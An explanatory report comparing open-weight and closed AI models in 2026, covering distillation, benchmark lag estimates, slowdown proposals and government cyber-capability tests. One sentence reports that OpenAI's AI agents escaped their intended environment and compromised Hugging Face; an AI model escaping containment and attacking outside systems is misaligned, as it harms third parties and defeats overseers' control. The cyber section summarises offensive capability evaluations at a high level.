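# Could open-weight AI development replace a slowed closed frontier?

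## What open-weight models are and what replacing the frontier would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the best-known AI systems are closed. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini run on servers their developers control, and people use them through an app or a programming interface (API). For some years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, usually by a few months. In 2026, people at the leading closed laboratories began saying publicly that AI development might have to slow down. If those laboratories did slow, the open-weight developers behind them might stall too, or they might keep going and take the lead.

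### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model takes in text as a list of numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on it. The result is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit the training text. What the model has learned is stored in those numbers, so anyone with a copy of them and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

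A large open-weight model can run on desktop computers. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, has 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Stored at one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta runs the model on two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

Producing the weights costs far more than running them, and developers produce them in two stages. The first, training on huge amounts of text and other data, yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. The second, post-training, covers everything after that, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a stronger model, Kimi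 K3.1 Pro, in October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the later model has the same base and differs mainly in its post-training, for which Moonshot reported much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Anyone else with K3's weights can attempt the second stage without paying for the first.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common rule of thumb for a base model is

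C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. N can be much smaller than the model's full size. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time, by the figures in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models by a company that tests AI systems. Suppose a developer trained a model with 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, with post-training to be added on top.

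Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same ability. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, since an ordinary paid account is enough to get the answers. Anthropic says the method uses much less compute than training from scratch and lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is not in dispute. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's industry letter defending open weights, also describes distillation as a widely used technique. Anthropic and the companies that signed the letter both want targeted legal remedies for abuse. The main difference is that the signatories worry more about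 rules that would also restrict legitimate use.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

An outsider cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with enough of its data and code for others to study and reconstruct it, under a licence that allows reuse. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the Olmo series as fully open models. Most downloadable models do not meet this standard. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines open-weight models as ones whose parameters are public without the full training code or dataset. People commonly call both kinds "open source", as press coverage of Kimi K3 often did.

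Irene Solaiman argued in a 2023 paper that openness is better seen as a gradient that depends on licence terms, access to data and the cost of running a model. For example, anyone can download Muse Spark Open, but the commercial terms of Meta's licence allow many developers, but not all, to use it for free.

A model can also be closed at launch and become open-weight later. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which became the strongest open-weight model, was closed for most of two weeks after its launch. Moonshot put it into its own apps and API in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier remarked that until then, "open-weight" described an intention. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

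An open-weight release therefore gives outsiders a finished model that they can run, inspect and train further, but not the means of making the next one. A university with K3's weights can adapt K3, but it doesn't have Moonshot's training data or computers, so a K4 would have to come from Moonshot or a company with similar resources. At the top end, "open-weight development" means a dozen or so organisations that choose to publish their models' weights while keeping their training processes largely private.

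### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight models, though American companies made a strong return in the autumn. The table lists one recent model from each main developer. The sizes come from Artificial Analysis and Meta, except for that of Amazon's Ergo, which comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Parameters | Active per token |
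|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
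| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Reflection | United States | Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion |

Several companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google publishes a family of smaller models, Gemma, and keeps Gemini closed. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of weights. The model it released in October was already in service, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Companies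 at the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, still keep their models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to models they do not release.

### The events of July 2026

Two open letters made the issue urgent. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) dates them to 24 and 28 July 2026.

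Kimi K3 came first, in the middle of the month. Willison noted at the time that Moonshot offered it through a website and API and promised the weights by 27 July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' ranking and trailed only the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that a gap once estimated at six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". That was probably too strong, because Raschka later counted 95 days between the release of the first closed model to reach K3's score and the publication of K3's weights.

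Reports then emerged that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many others responded on 24 July with the industry letter, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces that push to K3's debut. Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following days, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

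The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared the next day. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly carry out AI research themselves. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

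Within a week, OpenAI had thus endorsed both leaving open weights unrestricted and preparing a way to slow the frontier. These positions are compatible only if progress by open-weight developers would not cancel out the time gained from a slowdown, or if the slowdown applied to them too.

### What "replacing" would take

Open developers could replace the closed frontier in a weak sense by reaching the level where the leading closed developers stopped. To replace it in a stronger sense, they would have to keep advancing beyond that level at roughly the old pace. Published measurements mostly help assess replacement in the weak sense, and they are easy to misread even for that purpose.

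The usual measurement is the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. (The score gap is a different quantity, the distance in points between the best open and best closed model on the same day.) Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose the closed leaders stopped tomorrow. Call the lag L, and let s be the speed of open-weight progress after the stop as a fraction of its speed before. If progress had been steady until then, open models would reach the frozen level after

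T = L / s

With L at four months and s at 1, that takes four months. If open progress fell to half its former speed, it would take eight months, and at a tenth of the speed, more than three years. The lag gives L but not s, because it was measured behind a moving leader and doesn't predict how fast open models would progress without one.

The number also rises as time passes without a better open release. Raschka put K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The count would have risen by the same 29 days if every closed laboratory had shut down on 5 November.

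Estimating s first requires knowing whether open-weight developers only follow others. A developer can trail on test scores and still be the first to find a useful technique, and a developer with a record of original methods is better placed to continue alone than one that has mostly reproduced other people's.

How much open-weight developers depend on the leaders is a separate question, and probably the most important one. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, gains less as it approaches that model's level. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If most open-weight progress came from distillation, s would fall steeply once the leaders stopped. If distillation only saves some money and time, s might stay close to 1. It could conceivably go higher if researchers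 and customers left the slowed laboratories for the open ones.

Someone would also have to pay for open-weight models at the frontier. Amazon and Nvidia can use a free model to sell cloud services and chips, and Moonshot sells access to its own. But none of them has had to fund the most expensive training run in the world and then give away the result. Meta's decision to hold back Muse Wonder suggests that a company can be willing to publish its weaker models but not its best, so an open-weight developer that took the lead might well stop releasing its weights.

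The law also has limited reach over open-weight models. Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that the original developer cannot control weights after release, and no later rule can recall K3.1 Pro from the people who have downloaded it. A rule can affect future training, but Amodei writes of models whose training is "out of reach of US law", which is why he wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

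### Three kinds of brake

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what exactly slows down. People use "slowdown" for at least three different measures.

A delayed release holds back a finished model while its developer continues training. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in 2026, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A delay stops only the public frontier, meaning the best released models. Open-weight developers may match it and appear to have caught up until the delay ends and the closed laboratory releases whatever it has built in the meantime. They also cannot distil from the withheld model, so a delay can slow them without affecting the closed laboratory's research.

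A limit on closed laboratories' training stops the leaders from building stronger systems but leaves everyone else free to build them. OpenAI adopted a partial, voluntary limit of this kind in the summer of 2026, pausing parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A mandatory limit in the United States alone would have much the same effect, because it would not cover Moonshot and DeepSeek. Under such limits, replacement in the strong sense is a real possibility, and the value of s determines how much time the limit gains.

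A limit on all training above a threshold applies to open and closed developers alike, and the threshold would most naturally be set in FLOP. The hypothetical base model above, at 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ but fall well below one of 10²⁶. Where such a limit held, open-weight developers could not take over the frontier by training larger models, but they could still look for ways to get more from the permitted compute and continue post-training the weights already in circulation. Whether the limit covered that post-training would depend on how it was drafted. K3.1 Pro came from a large amount of new reinforcement learning on an existing base model, and a rule that counted only the new operations might allow a similar project. "Pacing the Frontier" refers to "frontier-wide progress", which suggests a limit of this broad kind, but it proposes no threshold and does not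 mention open weights.

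## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from about two to ten months, although most use the same models. They differ in the tests they use, the date from which they measure the lag and what they count as catching up. These choices matter because the lag is the L in T = L / s. If open developers kept their pace after the leaders stopped, the closed laboratories' lead would last about two months on the lowest estimate and about ten on the highest.

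### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage a model gets right. Most benchmarks wear out within a few years, some within months, because models reach nearly full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore takes some way of joining old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

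score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 142 should score about 17% and one with a capability of 158 about 83%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, both would score above 99%, so the result would barely separate them.

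Epoch AI uses a computer to find the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models don't need scores on the same set of tests, as long as other results link them. If model A has scores on tests 1 and 2 and model B has scores on tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put them on the same scale. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if that model has no new results.

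As a rough guide to what ECI points mean, Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. By that rule, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

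### From three months to four

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months and the score gap at about 7 points. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards repeated the analysis for the first five months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 1 June a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The 90% confidence interval for the score gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so the apparent widening since October is within the margin of error.

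For each date from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag for each date is the number of days between that day and the date itself, and the published figure is the average lag over all dates.

"Significantly better" refers to a lenient statistical test. Epoch AI redrew its benchmark scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

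Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends heavily on the rule used. Moonshot released its weights on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.60. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at release. By 28 May, with no better open-weight model in the index, the lag had grown to 191 days.

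The lenient rule could easily halve the first of those figures. GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the lead in December, scored only 2.6 points more than K2.6, and the uncertainty on each score is larger than that. If K2.6 beat it in 5% of the refits, the lag would be counted from 5 February 2026, when stronger closed models replaced GPT-5.2 Pro at the top, and would be 74 days at release.

For a slowdown, the strict rule is the better guide because an open model that might be as good as the old leader hasn't clearly replaced it. The 8-point score gap also fits the longer figure, since the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year.

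Another advantage of the score gap is that it measures how far behind open models are separately from how fast they improve. If the closed leaders stopped improving, open developers would catch up in a time equal to the gap divided by their own rate of progress. An 8-point gap would take seven months to close at 14 points a year, or 16 months at 6 points a year, the pace of the frontier before reasoning models.

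### A second index and the same models

Artificial Analysis publishes a comparable scale, the Progress Index. It compares models released years apart using item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

Raschka took the K3.1 Pro figures, 64 days at release and 93 a month later, from this index. The lag is counted from the day an open model's weights became public back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

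The best open-weight model on this index is thus about three months ahead of the best American one. Moonshot also made the leading open-weight models in April and July, so the lag of open models in 2026 depends largely on one company in Beijing. If Moonshot failed or stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow at once.

The same rule gives different lags for three well-known models when applied to the ECI scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September. For Kimi K3, the ECI lag is counted up to 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

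| Open-weight model | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on the ECI | First closed model above it on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days | 33 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | 34 days | o1 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days | 144 days | GPT-5.4 Pro |

These results depend on tiny differences in score. OpenAI released GPT-4o 71 days before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, but GPT-4o scores 128.80 on the ECI and the Llama model 128.97, so GPT-4o narrowly misses counting as the first to reach that level. Another 0.2 points would have made the ECI lag 71 days also. K3's lag may instead be too long, because GPT-5.4 Pro scores only 1.2 points higher and may not really be better. The lag for a single model is therefore uncertain by a month or two, even if the tests themselves are sound.

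### Timing each level separately

A threshold clock measures how long open models take to match closed ones on a single benchmark, without a combined index. It divides the benchmark's scores into levels, for example every five percentage points. The clock for each level starts when a closed model first passes it and stops when an open model does.

OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels on various benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, passed several of the same levels on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days (4.3 months) for each. R1's lag on the Progress Index is the same. Its lag on the ECI is only 34 days because R1 scores about four points above o1-preview there, so the lag is measured from the full version of o1 in December.

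Measurements of this kind on 17 benchmarks, with about 110 crossings up to the spring of 2026, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The difference is most likely because open developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. They can train on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, or fail to remove leaked questions from their training data. Epoch AI cites evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and warns that its index may therefore understate the gap. An open model can match a closed one on a well-known coding test but do worse on a program that nobody has used as a test.

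But the private figure is probably too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, under agreements that no data will be stored. These companies sometimes set up a model badly, which lowers its score. Some tests also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed laboratories' programming interfaces. Both could have helped closed models reach a given score earlier, which would lengthen the measured lag. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score first by luck.

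Developers themselves reported many of the older public benchmark scores, including those on the general-knowledge test MMLU, under settings that varied between companies. Some benchmarks were also never run on the open model that would have been the first to match a closed model's score, so the analysts had to judge which matches to accept as the end of the lag.

None of these problems explains away the difference, and six to eight months seems a fair estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work. The lag may be longer for everyday use, since large closed laboratories see more of what business customers ask for, but this is speculation because no benchmark here measures it.

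### Which date a lag belongs to

R1 was released in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. That gap can describe either how long open developers took to match the best closed model of September 2024 or how far the best open model was behind closed models at R1's release.

The forward figure is more useful for deciding whether to slow the closed frontier, but nearly all published figures look back because the forward lag isn't known yet for current models. On 3 December no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's 368 points on the Progress Index, so figures based on completed lags don't include Fable 5.2. If open developers had just run into a serious obstacle, those figures would not show it until the developers got past it. Daily counts like Epoch AI's show the delay sooner because they keep rising while it lasts.

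### The year-long lag of 2024 and whether catching up has become faster

In 2024, a common estimate was that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. The ECI scores from September 2026 support a lag of roughly that length for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The first open-weight model to score higher was Llama 3.1 405B, released more than 16 months later. An average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025 is hard to reconcile with that gap unless near ties count as catching up. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval more than nine points wide.

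That period also offers a rare look at how open models progress when the top score barely rises. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no model since has led for even four months. When Claude 3 Opus took over in February 2024, its score was only 0.3 points higher. Meanwhile, the best open-weight score rose from 110 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to 129 for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That is nearly 14 points a year, the same pace as the closed frontier since reasoning models arrived.

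So open developers kept improving when the top score stalled. This is weak evidence about s, because they already knew that the level they were aiming for was possible, and they could study GPT-4 through its public interface. Meta also used a lot of compute to close the remaining gap. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models now catch up much faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks. In each era, they pick an early closed model and measure how long it took for an open model to match its combined score.

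In the first era, early scaling, the target was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B later passed it with 86, roughly 17 months after OpenAI had opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, the target was o1, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

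Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a halving with each era, based on four comparisons for which they chose the eras, models and tests. R1 shows how much those choices matter. It was 34 days behind on the ECI and 130 on the Progress Index, but in their comparison the original R1 doesn't count as having caught up, because it was still 12.1 points short.

The claim also conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that the lag has grown since early 2025, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time to reach a fixed target, while the other methods compare open models with a leader that keeps changing. When K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues also calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a leading model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one.

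Faster progress by open and closed models alike would by itself produce much of the halving in catch-up time. Suppose open models always stay 8 ECI points behind. If the frontier rises by 6 points a year, they lag by 16 months. If it rises by 14 points a year, they lag by seven months, although they are no closer in ability. Shorter catch-up times don't necessarily mean that open developers are closing in on the leaders. They do suggest that open models would catch up with a frozen frontier sooner now than in 2023, provided that open developers could keep up their recent pace on their own.

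### Closed models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate so far compares released models. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that closed laboratories may reach a given level of performance earlier with unreleased models. An index can't include those models if outsiders have never tested them.

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Adding those 114 days to a public lag of four months gives almost eight months, but this overstates the difference because open developers also need time between training and release.

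The closed laboratories' lead in unreleased models matters most if a slowdown only delays releases, because the gap between public models would then shrink without the real gap shrinking. If the laboratories stopped training, they could still release models they had already built, and the best public scores would keep rising for some months. Open developers would then have to match a score several points higher than the last one before the stop was announced.

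### Whether an open-weight model has ever led

No open model has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since at least GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 23 models that set a record between March 2023 and June 2026, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and all of them were closed. In recent data, the open model closest to the record is Kimi K3, which scored 157.33 points against 162.48 for Claude Fable 5.

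Open models have moved closer to closed ones on the Intelligence Index, the better-known ranking from Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company often changes the tests, and the October 2026 version dropped four, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Because the index has no fixed scale, a score of 67 from 2025 can't be compared with a score of 55 from 2026, and only the order of models on a given day means much.

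In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second in the world, behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) ranked that model fourth with 54 points, three behind the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after K2.6, and by the end of the month Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at six points. The gap was back to three points in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5.

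K3.1 Pro came closest in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on launch day, gives its score as 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, so an open developer had passed the flagship models of OpenAI and Google on a general index. The score counts for open weights only from 4 November, when Moonshot published them.

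K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but by 3 December, a month after K3.1 Pro's release, it was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. K2.6 had fallen behind in the same way within days. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

Some narrower rankings are exceptions. K3 debuted in first place on a leaderboard where developers vote for the better of two web pages, and Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may score above Fable 5 on their selection of agent benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't trust benchmarks to represent real work.

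K3 would also have led the ECI if the closed laboratories had released nothing after February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex held the record then, at 156.22, and K3 passed that score in July. This would count as replacement in the weak sense within five months, assuming Moonshot would have built the same model without GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 to study.

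## Government and independent tests of open models

How Kimi K3 compared with American models in July 2026 depended heavily on who chose the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published at launch, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. A week later, the British and American governments reported that K3 was far behind the leading American models at cyberattack tasks.

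The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. They don't sell models, they run the tests themselves, and they keep some of their tasks secret. Epoch AI and METR do similar work outside government.

CAISI isn't entirely neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and the announcement from NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI publishes its scores and methods, so readers can judge the results separately from the politics.

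### General ability

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall in the spring. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Both lags are longer than the four-month average on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

CAISI's overall measure uses the formula behind that index without the slope and assigns a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. If the leading model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower should solve it about 9% of the time.

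The individual scores, in per cent, show where GLM-5.2 fell behind.

| Test | Tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
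| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The near ties in science and mathematics are weak evidence that the models are equally capable, because every model scores close to full marks. PortBench is more informative. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning to public tests probably explains part of the difference. PortBench also requires more work than SWE-Bench Verified, so CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for it, and no model is near its ceiling. It would therefore separate the models more even without such tuning.

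Bad hosting is unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's results here, although it can lower open models' scores on private tests. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of the scores Z.ai reported.

### Cyber tests

Independent testers have measured cyber skills more often than any other ability, because governments regard them as a security risk. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

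The lower end of the 2026 range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI gave every model five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks even when new.

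AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats this comparison as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going.

The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may differ. AISI gave all models the same number of tokens. A comparison at equal cost would have favoured the open models by allowing them more attempts, though these would help only if a model sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

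K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 software flaws that scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

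The two institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

The comparison also shows how fast the closed frontier was moving. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score, at 57.2%. In the report two weeks later, the leading American models averaged 19 points more. The set-ups may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one, but that difference is only 2.6 points.

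AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but open models did so within months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but in September CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

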